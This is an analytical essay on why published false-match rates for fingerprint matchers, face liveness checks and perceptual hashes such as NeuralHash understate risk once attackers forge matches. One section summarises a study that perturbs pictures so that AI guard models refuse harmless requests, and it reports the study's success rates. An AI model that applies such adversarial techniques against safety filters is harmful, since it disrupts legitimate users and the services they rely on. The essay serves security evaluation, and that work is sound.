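In 2017 Aditi Roy, Nasir Memon and Arun Ross tested commercial fingerprint software for wolves, meaning prints that match many other people's. They called a print a MasterPrint if it matched at least 4% of the others in a sample. Phones have small sensors that capture only part of a finger, so they store several partial prints and accept a match with any of them. NYU Tandon's *So You Think You Can Secure Your Mobile Phone With a Fingerprint?* reports an average of 92 MasterPrints in each batch of 800 partial prints, but only one among 800 full prints.

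Boing Boing's *Masterprints* (2017) quotes the paper's main results. The researchers set the software to a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 and allowed five attempts, each with a different MasterPrint. They matched 26.46% of users in a collection with 12 partial prints per finger and 65.20% in one with about 80.

Comparing these percentages directly with 1 in 1,000 exaggerates the effect of the attack, because that false match rate applies to a comparison with one stored print. Five ordinary prints, each compared with a user's 12 stored prints, make 60 comparisons and would match up to 6% of users. With 80 stored prints there are 400 comparisons, and ordinary prints could match up to a third of users. Much of the 65% is therefore due to the number of stored prints, and the 26% is better evidence of what an attacker can gain by choosing the prints.

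The 2017 team built its artificial prints as lists of minutiae, which can't be presented to a sensor. In *DeepMasterPrints*, Bontrager, Roy and colleagues (2017) produced complete images. They trained a neural network to turn 100 numbers into a realistic partial fingerprint, then spent three days searching for numbers whose fingerprint matched as many people as possible. The search used only the match results, not gradients. They tested the best prints on 360 people whose prints had not been used in the search, each with 12 stored partial prints.

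| False match rate per stored print | Users an ordinary print would match, at most | Users one DeepMasterPrint matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 76.67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 22.50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% | 1.11% |

One artificial print matched 81 of the 360 people at the middle setting but only four at the strictest. Bontrager and colleagues thought the strictest setting unlikely in practice because it would inconvenience genuine users, but NIST now requires it.

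The prints were much less reliable on software the search had not used. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a print designed for phone sensors matched 2.78% of users on Bozorth3, an open-source matcher, and 3.61% on a commercial one. The paper describes the Bozorth3 result as around 30 times better than an average fingerprint, but this compares a rate per user with a rate per stored print. An ordinary print could match up to 1.2% of users, so the true advantage may be little more than twofold. Another print, developed from inked fingerprints, matched 23.06% of users on Bozorth3 but only 0.83% on the commercial matcher.

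None of these experiments involved a real phone, and they used many partial prints of a single finger per person, as Roy, Memon and Ross (2019) explain in *MasterPrint Attack Resistance*. Enrolling several fingers would probably increase the risk, but the tests did not measure that. The results are weak evidence about Touch ID, whose published rate is lower than any setting tested and covers the whole enrolled finger. But they show that a false match rate can be correct for ordinary prints and still be far too low for a deliberately chosen one.

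The 2019 paper also proposes a defence. When a user enrols a finger, the phone favours partial prints that look least like 30 known MasterPrints. Tests against MasterPrints not used in the selection suggested that this can reduce the risk without rejecting more genuine users. The researchers did not build new MasterPrints to defeat the defence.

### Fakes, deepfakes and injected video in recent tests

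MasterPrints suit an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. An attacker with a photograph of the victim's face or a fingerprint from the victim's glass can make a copy instead, and the wolf attack probability does not cover that attack. Systems try to stop copies with a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is at the sensor.

DHS tested 18 face liveness checks in one phase of its Remote Identity Validation Rally. That phase covered threats such as deepfakes, masks and digital displays, according to SC Media's *DHS ramps up fight against deepfake ID fraud*. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported the results in 2026. Of the 12 passive systems, which need only a picture of the user, one met the threshold for stopping attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users.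 Three of the six active systems, which ask the user to do something, met the threshold. One of them stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users.

That trade-off is a reason to publish a third number alongside the other two. In *LivDet2025*, a competition for fingerprint systems, Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025) found that an entry called UNIFESP accepted only 0.22% of fake fingers but rejected genuine users 99.7% of the time, so it was hardly usable. An entry from the company Dermalog rejected only 18.8% of genuine users but accepted 50.7% of the fakes. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* describes a measure that combines the two kinds of error, introduced in the 2023 revision of ISO/IEC 30107-3. Adding the rates gives 99.9% for UNIFESP and 69.5% for Dermalog, which shows that neither is a good system.

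An attacker can also bypass the camera with an injection attack, which feeds a recorded or AI-generated video directly into the software as if the camera had just filmed it. A liveness check that looks for the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen will find neither. NIST's guidelines give no maximum success rate for injection attacks. They recommend checking that the sensor and the device around it are genuine, and they require this check when the comparison happens on a central server.

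Public figures on injection attacks come mostly from vendors. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, advertises a 0% success rate for presentation attacks in two certification programmes and says it has passed a European standard for detecting injection attacks. A pass does not show how many injected videos the testers tried or how good the videos were.

### How long a measured rate lasts

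If a system stops all 150 attacks with one kind of mask, its measured rate is 0%, but by the rule of three the true rate for such masks could still be as high as 2%. More trials would lower that limit but would not show how the system handles a mask made in a different way. FaceTec, another vendor, urged NIST to require a rate of 0, but no test could establish that rate for attacks in general, because a test can only include attacks that somebody has thought of.

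Even for a known type of attack, the rate depends on the testers' skill. Roy, Memon and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Methods for Generating Synthetic MasterPrint Templates*, returned to the 2017 problem with better search methods. They used the same matching software at its strictest setting, 1 in 10,000. Five prints from the original search had matched 4.72% of users, and five from the best new search matched 17.50%. Anyone relying on the earlier figure would have underestimated the risk almost fourfold.

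New materials have a similar effect. Some of the fake fingers in LivDet2025 were made with moulds based on photographs of the prints people leave on phone screens. With some materials, the liveness checks accepted more than half of these fakes as real. A checker for fingerprints photographed with a phone camera correctly classified at least 95% of pictures from iPhones and a Samsung Galaxy, but only 56% from a Huawei phone absent from its training data. Orrù and colleagues consider unknown attacks an open problem.

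The standards therefore have to keep changing. The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to its presentation attack tests in 2023, and Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* lists injection attacks among the new subjects in NIST's guidelines. A certificate issued before these changes may accurately report a low attack rate without covering the attack a criminal would use today.

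An attack success rate is only a lower bound, so a high rate is more informative than a low one. Dermalog's 50.7% shows that its entry was weak, whatever other attacks exist. A rate of 1% is useful only if the report also states which attacks the testers tried, when they tried them and how much effort they made. With those details, a buyer can at least rule out the worst systems and tell when a result needs replacing, which an accidental rate alone does not allow.

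The wolf attack probability would be more durable because it covers every input, not only those someone has tried. But calculating it requires a mathematical analysis of the whole system, which is feasible for a simple minutiae matcher but much harder for a large neural network. Searches like the one for DeepMasterPrints can only provide a lower bound on the probability. Une and colleagues left open how to build a biometric system that provably has no strong wolves.

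Apple could have published a second rate for NeuralHash in August 2021, because methods for forging matches were already public. A test like the later one by Struppek and colleagues would have given a rate of about 90% to report alongside the tiny accidental rate. Better attacks could not have raised that figure much, so it would not have gone out of date. The public could have seen from the start that the system's resistance to forged matches depended almost entirely on the steps that followed a match.

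## Whether secrecy, a second detector and human review stop engineered matches

Getting someone reported would have taken more than fooling NeuralHash. Apple planned to keep the codes on its list secret, to recheck the pictures from a flagged account with an undisclosed second hash, and to have employees look at those pictures before reporting anyone. Hardly anyone disputes that NeuralHash is easy to fool, so the debate about engineered matches is mostly about how well these safeguards would have worked.

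### Secret codes

A forger needs a code that is on the list. Someone who knows every detail of NeuralHash can give a photograph almost any code they like, but nearly all of the 2^96 possible codes are not on the list. Apple encrypted the list with a key that only it held, so nobody could read the codes off a phone. The phone also could not determine whether a picture matched, so a forger could not use it to find targets by trial and error.

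*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* makes the strongest claim for this defence. Its scheme keeps the codes encrypted even while software compares them, and the paper calls forged matches "impossible to achieve", even after a data leak. That claim is too strong, because encryption hides only the stored copy of a code. Anyone who has the original picture and the hash function can compute the code again. The stored codes in this scheme belong to AI-generated pictures, and an attacker could presumably get one of those pictures by asking the image generator.

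Apple's list had the same weakness. In *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, on his blog Educated Guesswork, Mozilla security expert Eric Rescorla expected at least some of the codes to get out, because an attacker who knows that a particular illegal picture is on the list can compute its code. Doing so means possessing child abuse images, a serious crime that would deter most pranksters, but only one person has to do it. That person could post the 96-bit code anywhere, and a forger needs only the code, not the picture, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atkscopes*.

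Keeping the list secret makes an attack more work but doesn't prevent it, because the forger doesn't have to be sure which codes are on the list. If half of the codes in circulation are on it and a victim saves 80 pictures, each forged to match a different code, about 40 will match, and the chance of reaching Apple's threshold of 30 is about 99%. If only one code in ten is on the list, the victim has to save about 400 pictures for a 96% chance. Apple's rule that two organisations must submit each code would have made the forger's guesses less reliable. Some forgeries would also have failed because NeuralHash can give the same picture slightly different codes on different devices, and the forger can't check the victim's phone.

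### Secret software

Apple had not published NeuralHash, and an attacker who doesn't know the function can't compute any codes. But outsiders needed barely two weeks to work out the version already on iPhones, according to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by 14 computer-security researchers.

Apple could hardly have hidden the function better without breaking its public promise that outside researchers could inspect the software on the phone and confirm that it looked only for pictures on the list. They can't do that without knowing how the software works. Abelson and colleagues consider this conflict between secrecy and inspection unavoidable in any system that scans people's own devices. They also cite the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle, which most security engineers still follow, that only a system's keys should have to be secret,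 not its design.

A hash that runs on a company's servers is easier to hide. Microsoft shares PhotoDNA only with companies that sign a nondisclosure agreement, which probably held attackers off for years. But a copy leaked from forensic software, and anyone has been able to read Deryck and colleagues' mathematical description of PhotoDNA since March 2026. Microsoft could not have predicted how long the secrecy would last.

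A company can also replace a function once its secret becomes known. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends this, along with disguising the code and running it in a protected part of the processor. It also warns that a company may be unable to move its list of codes to the new function. The new codes can't be computed from the old ones, so somebody has to run the new function on the original pictures, and Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer note that these are sometimes no longer available. The problem is smaller for abuse images, because organisations such as NCMEC keep the originals.

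Zhang and colleagues suggest a form of secrecy closer to Kerckhoffs's principle. The scanner would measure many features in each picture but compare only a random selection of them, which the company keeps secret. The selection works like a key, so the company could publish the rest of the design. Like the secret scrambling that protects a Bloom filter, this method suits a server better than a phone. Zhang and colleagues report no experiment on it, so nobody knows how much harder it would make forgery.

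### What a second hash adds

Apple expected some attackers to get past the secrecy. Once an account had passed the threshold, Apple's servers would have compared low-resolution copies of the matching pictures with the list again, using a different perceptual hash. Apple wrote that it chose this hash to reject pictures altered to fool NeuralHash. Only pictures that the second hash confirmed would have gone to a reviewer.

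The probability that a picture fools both hashes is

Pr[fools both] = Pr[fools NeuralHash] × Pr[fools the second hash, given that it fools NeuralHash].

If each hash falsely matches one ordinary picture in a million and the two fail independently, both will falsely match one ordinary picture in a trillion. A doctored picture gets a false match on the first hash about 90% of the time, the success rate that Struppek and colleagues measured. If the alterations have no effect on the second hash, it would still reject nearly all of these pictures, and only about 9 doctored pictures in 10 million would match both.

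The attacker's chances depend mainly on that last factor, the transfer rate, which is the share of NeuralHash forgeries that also fool the second hash. The table shows how those chances change with the transfer rate if forgeries succeed or fail independently.

| NeuralHash forgeries that also fool the second hash | Chance that at least one of 30 gets through | Forgeries needed for 30 to get through on average |
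|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 33,000 | 30 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 300 |
| 1 in 2 | almost 100% | 60 |

The middle and right columns differ greatly, so it matters how many of the 30 pictures the second hash had to confirm. Apple's threat model review doesn't give the number. Even a 1% transfer rate would be a problem if one confirmed picture was enough to send an account to a reviewer, but that rate would be close to harmless if all 30 had to pass.

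### Whether two hashes fail together

Two hashes can produce codes that look unrelated and still make the same mistakes. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a second hash that runs the first hash's code through SHA-1. Any two pictures that share the first code then also share the second. A useful second hash has to measure something different about the picture itself. Rescorla guessed that Apple's second hash had a similar structure to NeuralHash but used different features. He wanted Apple to publish statistics on how often the two hashes make the same mistakes, which it could have done without revealing how the second one works.

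Educated Guesswork explains in another post that the second hash also has to stay secret, or an attacker can alter a picture until it matches under both hashes. The second hash would have been easier to keep secret than NeuralHash, because it would have run on servers instead of a billion phones. If it had leaked, Apple could have replaced it without updating anyone's phone.

Brad Dwyer quickly tested a second detector in August 2021, on the day the first forged NeuralHash match became public. He described in a Roboflow post how he ran the two matching pictures, a photograph of a dog and an artificial image, through CLIP, an OpenAI neural network that compares pictures with words. Out of 10,000 common English words, CLIP ranked "dog" second for the photograph, just behind "lycos". The closest words for the artificial image were "generated" and "ir". Because CLIP distinguished the two pictures,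 Dwyer concluded that fooling both networks at once would be much harder.

He is probably right, but one pair of pictures is very little evidence. The artificial image was an odd grey pattern that a victim would be unlikely to keep, and whoever made it wasn't trying to fool CLIP. An attacker could download CLIP and search for an image that fools it as well, which is why Apple's second hash had to be secret.

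Abelson and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They write that attacks on perceptual hashes are "highly transferable", and that attackers can defeat several hashes together. Their evidence comes from *It's Not What It Looks Like* (2021), in which Hao, Luo and colleagues attacked a picture search that used five hashes at once. After they altered a picture to defeat all five, the search never returned the original among its top five results. They concluded that adding more hashes is not enough against an attacker who adapts.

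But these pictures escaped a match, which is much easier than causing one. In an example from Hao and colleagues, a 64-bit code escapes a match if it differs from the original in at least 20 bits. About 99.9% of all possible codes do, so an attacker can aim for almost any code. A forger has to reach the remaining 0.1%, or a single code if the scanner requires an exact match, and the same picture has to do this for both hashes. The attackers in this study also had access to all five hashes, whereas Apple's second hash was secret. The experiment is therefore good evidence that using several known hashes doesn't stop evasion, but weak evidence that Apple's combination would have failed against forgery.

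Zhang and colleagues used one general method to forge matches on four very different functions, PhotoDNA, PDQ, NeuralHash and the open-source pHash. In tests on 50 pairs of pictures, it succeeded every time on all but NeuralHash, where it succeeded 92% or 98% of the time, depending on how the researchers measured visible changes. They counted NeuralHash codes that differed in up to 16 of 96 bits as matches, a looser standard than Apple's if its scanner required exact matches. They attacked each function separately, so the results don't show whether one picture can produce false matches on two at once, but they suggest that an attacker who learned what the second hash was would already have a method for attacking it.

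Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend combining hashes of different kinds. Together, these studies favour the defenders as long as the second hash is secret and works differently from the first. Neither side has shown what happens if the second hash leaks, which would require testing forgeries aimed at both hashes at once.

### What reviewers can recognise

Pictures that passed both hashes would have gone to Apple's reviewers. Apple instructed them to confirm "one thing only", that the low-resolution copies showed child sexual abuse. If the copies didn't, the reviewers would have left the account alone and passed the case to Apple's engineers. This would have stopped obviously harmless forgeries, such as landscapes, and the engineers would have learned that someone was attacking the system. Levy and Robinson's claim that engineered matches are equivalent to accidental ones relies on this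 step.

Because Apple did not have the original illegal pictures, the reviewers could not compare a match with the picture it was supposed to copy, which would expose most forgeries at a glance. They had to judge each match by itself, at low resolution. Struppek and colleagues warn that attackers could frame innocent users, and the most plausible way is to start from legal pornography whose adult subjects look young. Shrinking such a picture removes some of the details that show a person's age.

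Suppose a reviewer wrongly confirms 5% of these pictures. If one confirmed picture is enough for a report, an account with 30 of them has a 79% chance of being reported by mistake. If the reviewer has to confirm at least half, the chance is negligible, provided the mistakes are independent. They may not be, since a reviewer who misjudges one picture of a person will probably misjudge others of the same person. Apple didn't publish its rule for reporting accounts or its reviewers' error rate, so the 5% is only an illustration.

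Human review can fail even without an attacker. In August 2022, The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed an infection in his toddler's groin because a nurse asked for pictures. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where an AI system flagged them. Google has human moderators check such pictures, but it still closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

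The detector was arguably not at fault. Google's system was meant to find new abuse images, not copies of known ones, and it had found a picture of a naked child. The picture was innocent because of why the father took it, which was not visible to the software or the moderator. Apple's scanner would have flagged the picture only by accident, because it was not on any list of known images. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often reviewers would accept a forgery. But it does show that they can go wrong when a picture's innocence depends on its context, and attackers can choose pictures of that kind.

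A low rate of reversals on appeal would not show that moderators rarely make mistakes. Many people don't appeal, and a company may repeat its mistake when they do. A case like the San Francisco father's would be counted as a correct decision, since the company never reversed it. If appeals corrected only one wrong decision in ten, the true error rate would be ten times the rate of reversals.

A reversal rate also describes only the pictures the moderators saw. If few or none of those were forgeries, it is another rate of accidental errors and can't show how the same moderators would perform on pictures an attacker had picked to mislead them.

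### Overloaded reviewers

False matches may serve an attacker even if reviewers reject them, because enough of them would force reviewers to rush or let real cases wait. Abelson and colleagues point out that causing false alarms is a standard way to disable all kinds of alarm systems, and suggest that protesters or people who distribute illegal images could do this to Apple. Educated Guesswork is less worried about false reports to the police, which review probably prevents quite well, but also expects review to cope poorly with very many matches.

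Attackers could overwhelm human review if they can produce forgeries faster than people can reject them. A reviewer who needs ten seconds per picture can check 2,880 in an eight-hour day. Zhang and colleagues needed about half an hour per PhotoDNA forgery on an ordinary six-core computer, so one computer could make 48 a day, and keeping a single reviewer busy would take 60 computers. At one minute per forgery, which is within the range Deryck and colleagues report for a laptop, two laptops would be enough. A laptop costs far less than a reviewer's salary, so an attack that was impractical in 2025 looks affordable now.

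An attacker could save even that effort by giving the same 30 pictures to many people. A company can counter this by grouping identical pictures and reviewing each one once. The attacker would then have to make a different forgery for every match, or at least vary the pictures enough to avoid the grouping. Scanners on a company's own servers can look for such groups across all accounts, which Abelson and colleagues count among the advantages of these scanners over those on phones. Apple's servers could have done so only for accounts above the threshold, but its reviewers would have seen only those accounts anyway.

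The second hash also helps protect reviewers from overload. If it stops 99% of the forgeries, the attacker needs 100 times as many to fill the reviewers' queue. It runs automatically, so it can check far more pictures than people can. But if attackers can fool it too, their forgeries will reach the reviewers and may overwhelm them.

### The privacy cost of review

Some critics object to human review even if it never makes a mistake, because a stranger has to look at someone's pictures. How much this matters depends on the attack. If an attacker sent a victim 30 forgeries, the reviewer would see the attacker's pictures, and Apple's encryption would keep the victim's other photographs hidden. The victim would lose little privacy, although the reviewer would learn that the victim had saved those pictures.

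An accidental match is worse in this respect because it can expose a picture the owner never meant to share. An attack on the list, in which someone plants a code that matches a picture many people already have, can do the same. Review can't undo the exposure, because the reviewer has to look at the picture to reject the match. The exposure went further in the San Francisco case, where police obtained a warrant for everything in the father's Google account before clearing him.

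Abelson and colleagues are more worried that a company could change the rules after deploying the system. A government might press Apple to lower the threshold of 30 matches, or to have its reviewers look for something other than child abuse. Apple promised to refuse such requests and argued that nobody could misuse the hash list without also corrupting the reviewers. Human review makes secret misuse harder, but it protects users only as long as the company keeps its promise, and no test of the hashes or the reviewers can show whether it will.

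### AI safety filters

Many detectors act on a match without human review. AI companies often place a separate model, called a guard model, in front of a chatbot or image editor. It checks each request, including any pictures, and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. People can't review millions of requests while the senders wait, so a false positive immediately blocks a safe request.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied how to cause such refusals on purpose. Their attacker wants harmless requests to fail, perhaps to damage a competitor, whereas most earlier attacks on guard models were meant to get harmful requests through. The attacker slightly alters ordinary pictures, such as landscapes or pets, and posts them online. Other people download the pictures and use them in their own requests, which the guard model then rejects. The attacker has full access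 to the guard model but can't know what text people will send with the pictures.

The researchers tested four guard models that check pictures and text together: Llama Guard 3 Vision, LLaVA-Guard, Qwen-Guard and ShieldVLM. They took 100 harmless pictures from each of two public collections and changed each colour value by at most 8 or 16 levels out of 255. They then paired every picture with ten realistic requests, such as editing instructions, that they had not used in preparing the attack.

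| Guard model | Refusals with changes of up to 8 levels | Refusals with changes of up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78% to 81% | 83% to 84% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 74% to 78% | 79% |
| Qwen-Guard | 78% to 81% | 83% to 86% |
| ShieldVLM | 70% to 73% | 76% to 77% |

The ranges cover the two collections. The paper summarises its results as success rates of 78% to 84%, but that is the range for Llama Guard 3 Vision. Across all four models the rates run from 70% to 86%. With unaltered pictures, the models refused at most 0.4% of the requests. That rate was bound to be close to zero, because the researchers had first removed pictures that Llama Guard considered unsafe and replaced any request that was refused when paired with the unaltered picture. It therefore doesn't measure how often the models refuse by accident.

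In about 77% to 81% of attempts, the researchers also got a harmless picture labelled with an offence they had chosen, such as violent crime or sexual content. A refused request is a small harm compared with a police report, and the user can try another picture. But a service that suspends people after repeated violations could punish someone for using pictures they found online. Simple processing before the check helped only somewhat. Compressing the pictures lowered the attack's success rate on Llama Guard from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them lowered it to 61%.

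A second detector looks much more promising. Pictures that Shi and colleagues prepared for one model fooled another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, probably because the models process pictures differently. If a service blocked a request only when two different detectors agreed, the attack's success rate would fall from around 80% to less than 4%. This is the best evidence so far for second detectors, and it contradicts the idea that attacks on image detectors always transfer.

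Requiring two filters to agree has two limitations. First, the researchers weren't trying to fool two models at once. They even regard low transfer between models as an advantage, because an attacker who runs a competing service wouldn't want to disrupt their own filter. Anyone can download the weights of models such as Llama Guard and LLaVA-Guard, so an attacker could prepare pictures that fool both. Second, requiring agreement lets more harmful requests through. If each filter independently catches 90% of them, both catch only 81%.

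A company can instead make false positives less harmful. Alongside its scanner, Apple announced a feature for children's phones that would warn a child before they opened a sexually explicit picture. The feature had no better defence against doctored pictures than NeuralHash did, and no reviewer at Apple would have noticed one, but a false alarm could do very little damage. Apple pointed out that a child who went past the warnings would find a harmless picture. Parents who had asked for notifications would get one if the child was under 13, and could look at the picture on the child's phone, while Apple would learn nothing.

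### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Critics and defenders could settle much of this disagreement for a particular system by testing its safeguards against skilled attackers. The attackers should know the first hash and have some of the codes on the list, because secrecy may fail at any time. If the other safeguards still stop them, the company doesn't have to rely on secrecy. Struppek and colleagues showed that such a test needs no illegal pictures, since a list made from photographs of dogs works just as well.

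The company should publish the share of forgeries against the first hash that also fool the second. It should measure this once with attackers who know nothing about the second hash and once with attackers who can use it freely. If none of 3,000 forgeries fooled the second hash in the first test, the transfer rate for that kind of attack would be below 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The second test would show how much protection would remain after a leak.

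Reviewers need a different test. The company could secretly mix forgeries, including legal pictures that are easy to misjudge, into their normal work and count how many they confirm. It should repeat the test when the queue is much longer than usual, because an attacker would want them to fail then. It should also state how many pictures in an account a reviewer has to confirm before making a report.

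The results would give a success rate for the whole attack. If 90% of forgeries fool the first hash, 1% of those also fool the second, and reviewers confirm 5% of the forgeries that fool both, about 1 forgery in 2,200 would get through. That is far more than one in a trillion, but it estimates a different risk, and people could judge whether that risk was acceptable. Each rate has to be measured on forgeries that passed the earlier steps, since those may be unusually good at passing the next one.

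Public records could supply evidence about systems already in use. Abelson and colleagues ask the FBI and NCMEC to publish how many reports reach each stage of an investigation, including prosecution and conviction. If companies also recorded why the other reports stopped short of conviction, the figures would show how often a detector matched a harmless picture, a reviewer misjudged one or the context cleared the person. People could still object to strangers looking at private photographs, however rarely the safeguards fail.

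## How often attackers would try, and what that does to the overall rate

A test of all the safeguards together would show how often an attack succeeds, but not how many people attackers would target. An innocent user's risk depends on both. If hardly anyone tried to forge a match, a scanner that was easy to fool might still wrongly report very few people.

### The overall rate

Let p be the accidental rate per account, a the share of innocent people whom somebody targets in a given year, and q the share of those attacks that succeed despite all the safeguards. The share of innocent people whom the system wrongly reports is then

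overall rate = (1 − a) × p + a × q.

If p is Apple's one in a trillion, attackers target one person in a billion, and q is 0.9, as if the safeguards did almost nothing, then accidents contribute about 1 in a trillion and attacks contribute 900 in a trillion. The overall rate is then about 900 times the published one. Reducing p to zero would lower the overall rate only from 901 in a trillion to 900.

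Among a billion users, that means 0.9 wrongful reports a year instead of 0.001. That is still very few, but the number would rise to 900 a year if attackers targeted one person in a million. The published figure would still imply one every thousand years.

Accidents and attacks contribute equally to the overall rate when q is about p/a, which is 1 in 1,000 if one person in a billion is targeted. The table shows the overall rate as a multiple of the published rate.

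| Innocent people targeted per year | q = 0.9 | q = 1 in 100 | q = 1 in 1,000 | q = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 901 | 11 | 2 | 1.001 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 90,000 | about 1,000 | about 100 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 9 million | about 100,000 | about 10,000 | 11 |

Suppose that 1% of forgeries fool the second hash, that reviewers confirm 5% of those, and that one confirmed picture is enough for a report. An attacker with 30 matching pictures then succeeds about 1.5% of the time. Even if attackers target only one person in a billion, the overall rate is 16 times the published rate.

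For most accounts, the gap between the rates of accidental flags and successful attacks is even wider, because one in a trillion was Apple's limit on the chance of an accidental flag for the largest libraries. An ordinary library's chance was so much smaller that no safeguard could make successful attacks that rare.

The overall rate also describes hardly anyone, because it averages the risk p faced by people who aren't under attack with the risk q faced by those who are. Levy and Robinson know of large-scale private tests suggesting that PhotoDNA's figure of 1 in 50 billion is about right, but they specify that this holds "in a non-adversarial model", which amounts to setting a to zero.

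### Mistakes in the calculation

A tiny published rate can mislead even if nobody attacks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss disasters to which experts assign very low probabilities, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of the disaster only on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability people need is

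P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

This has the same form as the overall rate, with a flawed argument in place of an attacker. In their example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The report's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

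A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Ord and colleagues also report that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals contained errors, though these were mostly slips in rounding and copying.

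Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake in estimating an extremely small probability is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high, because nearly every other value is larger. With ordinary probabilities, a mistake could just as easily go either way. If the estimate is one in a trillion, the true rate can't be lower by more than one in a trillion, but it can be higher by a million times that much.

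Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that Apple's calculation contained a serious flaw, perhaps in its assumption that false matches are independent, and that if it did, the true rate was one in a million. A careful outsider should have put the risk per account at about one in a billion. A stricter match threshold would lower the calculated rate but barely change this estimate, because nearly all of the estimated risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

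This uncertainty would mean a 99.9% chance that accidental false positives affected practically nobody, and a 0.1% chance that they affected about a thousand out of a billion users every year. Apple would probably have found out which was true soon after launch, when its reviewers saw the flagged accounts. Years without an attack, however, would be much less reassuring, because someone could start attacking at any time.

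Ord and colleagues recommend backing up a calculation with a second, independent argument. Human review could serve that purpose for accidental matches, because it doesn't depend on Apple's calculation. If the calculation and the review each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of each other, the chance of both failing would be 1 in a million. An attacker who picks pictures that mislead reviewers makes the two less independent.

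They also restrict their argument to high-stakes cases. They write that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not call for this kind of analysis. By that standard, a single user has little reason to care whether the risk is one in a trillion or one in a billion. The difference matters more to a company with a billion users, or to a court deciding whether a particular match is genuine.

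### DNA matches and laboratory errors

Courts already face this problem with DNA evidence. An expert may testify that only one unrelated person in a billion would match the DNA from a crime scene. This random-match probability leaves out laboratory mistakes, such as swapping two samples or misreading a result. In the early 2000s, commentators generally estimated that when two samples really differed, laboratories reported a match between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 times. American juries usually heard the random-match probability but rarely any figure for laboratory error.

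In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The evidence included a DNA match, but the laboratory had failed to separate the attacker's DNA from the victim's and had mistaken the mixture for one person's profile. Durham left prison in 1997, after further tests ruled him out.

The effect of such errors is greatest when there is little other evidence. Suppose that police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, and that before the match the odds of this person being the source were 1 to 1,000. Let r be the random-match probability and f the chance that the laboratory reports a match between samples that differ. If the laboratory always reports a true match, then

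odds after the match = odds before × 1 / (r + (1 − r) × f).

If r is one in a billion and the laboratory never errs, the odds that the suspect is the source become a million to one. If f is 1 in 1,000, the odds are about 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If f is 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 91%. A better DNA test that lowered r to one in a trillion would leave both percentages practically unchanged.

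These rates may overestimate the risk of error in database searches, because laboratories usually process the two samples at different times and are unlikely to swap or contaminate them. Laboratories can still misread a result, as happened in Durham's case.

Attacks also raise the chance that a reported user is innocent. Suppose that 100,000 of a scanner's billion users keep known illegal images, and that the company reports all of them. The published rate alone implies a 1 in 100 million chance that a reported user is innocent. If attackers also target one innocent person in a million and succeed 90% of the time, the company reports 900 innocent people as well, and the chance rises to about 1 in 112. A report is still strong evidence of guilt, but an investigator who trusted the published rate would have no reason to look for a forgery.

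### A decade without known attacks

Levy and Robinson knew of no real attack on perceptual hashes in more than a decade of use. This is the best direct evidence that attackers rarely try, and it is a good reason to doubt that forged matches were common before 2022.

A record with no observed attacks can't show that attacks were rare enough for the published rate to be accurate. If a company scanned a billion accounts for ten years, would have noticed every attack, and saw none, the rule of three would show only that attackers target fewer than 3 in 10 billion accounts a year. With q at 0.9, the overall rate could still be 270 times the published one. If the company would have noticed only one attack in a hundred, the overall rate could be 27,000 times the published one.

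Companies could easily miss attacks. A moderator can reject a harmless picture without knowing why the software matched it, and a forgery that fools everyone is recorded as a correct match. The decade was also an unusually quiet period from which to estimate how often attackers would try, because PhotoDNA's design was secret for most of it and nobody published a tool for forging NeuralHash matches until August 2021.

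### Planting real images

Levy and Robinson also list an attack they call image seeding, in which someone sends real abuse images to a person or group they want to harm. This suggests another reason to expect few forgeries, since planting a real image requires no knowledge of hash functions and reviewers will confirm the match because it is correct. Abelson and colleagues report that people already harass journalists by sending them abuse images and then reporting them to the authorities.

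But planting illegal images has disadvantages that forgery doesn't. The attacker has to possess and send them, which is a serious crime, and a victim who sees one will probably delete it or call the police instead of uploading it to iCloud Photos. A forger needs only codes from the list, not the illegal images. A doctored beach photograph is lawful to hold, and the victim may keep it for years without suspecting anything. Abelson and colleagues warn that innocent-looking pictures and automated reporting could let people harass others this way on a larger scale.

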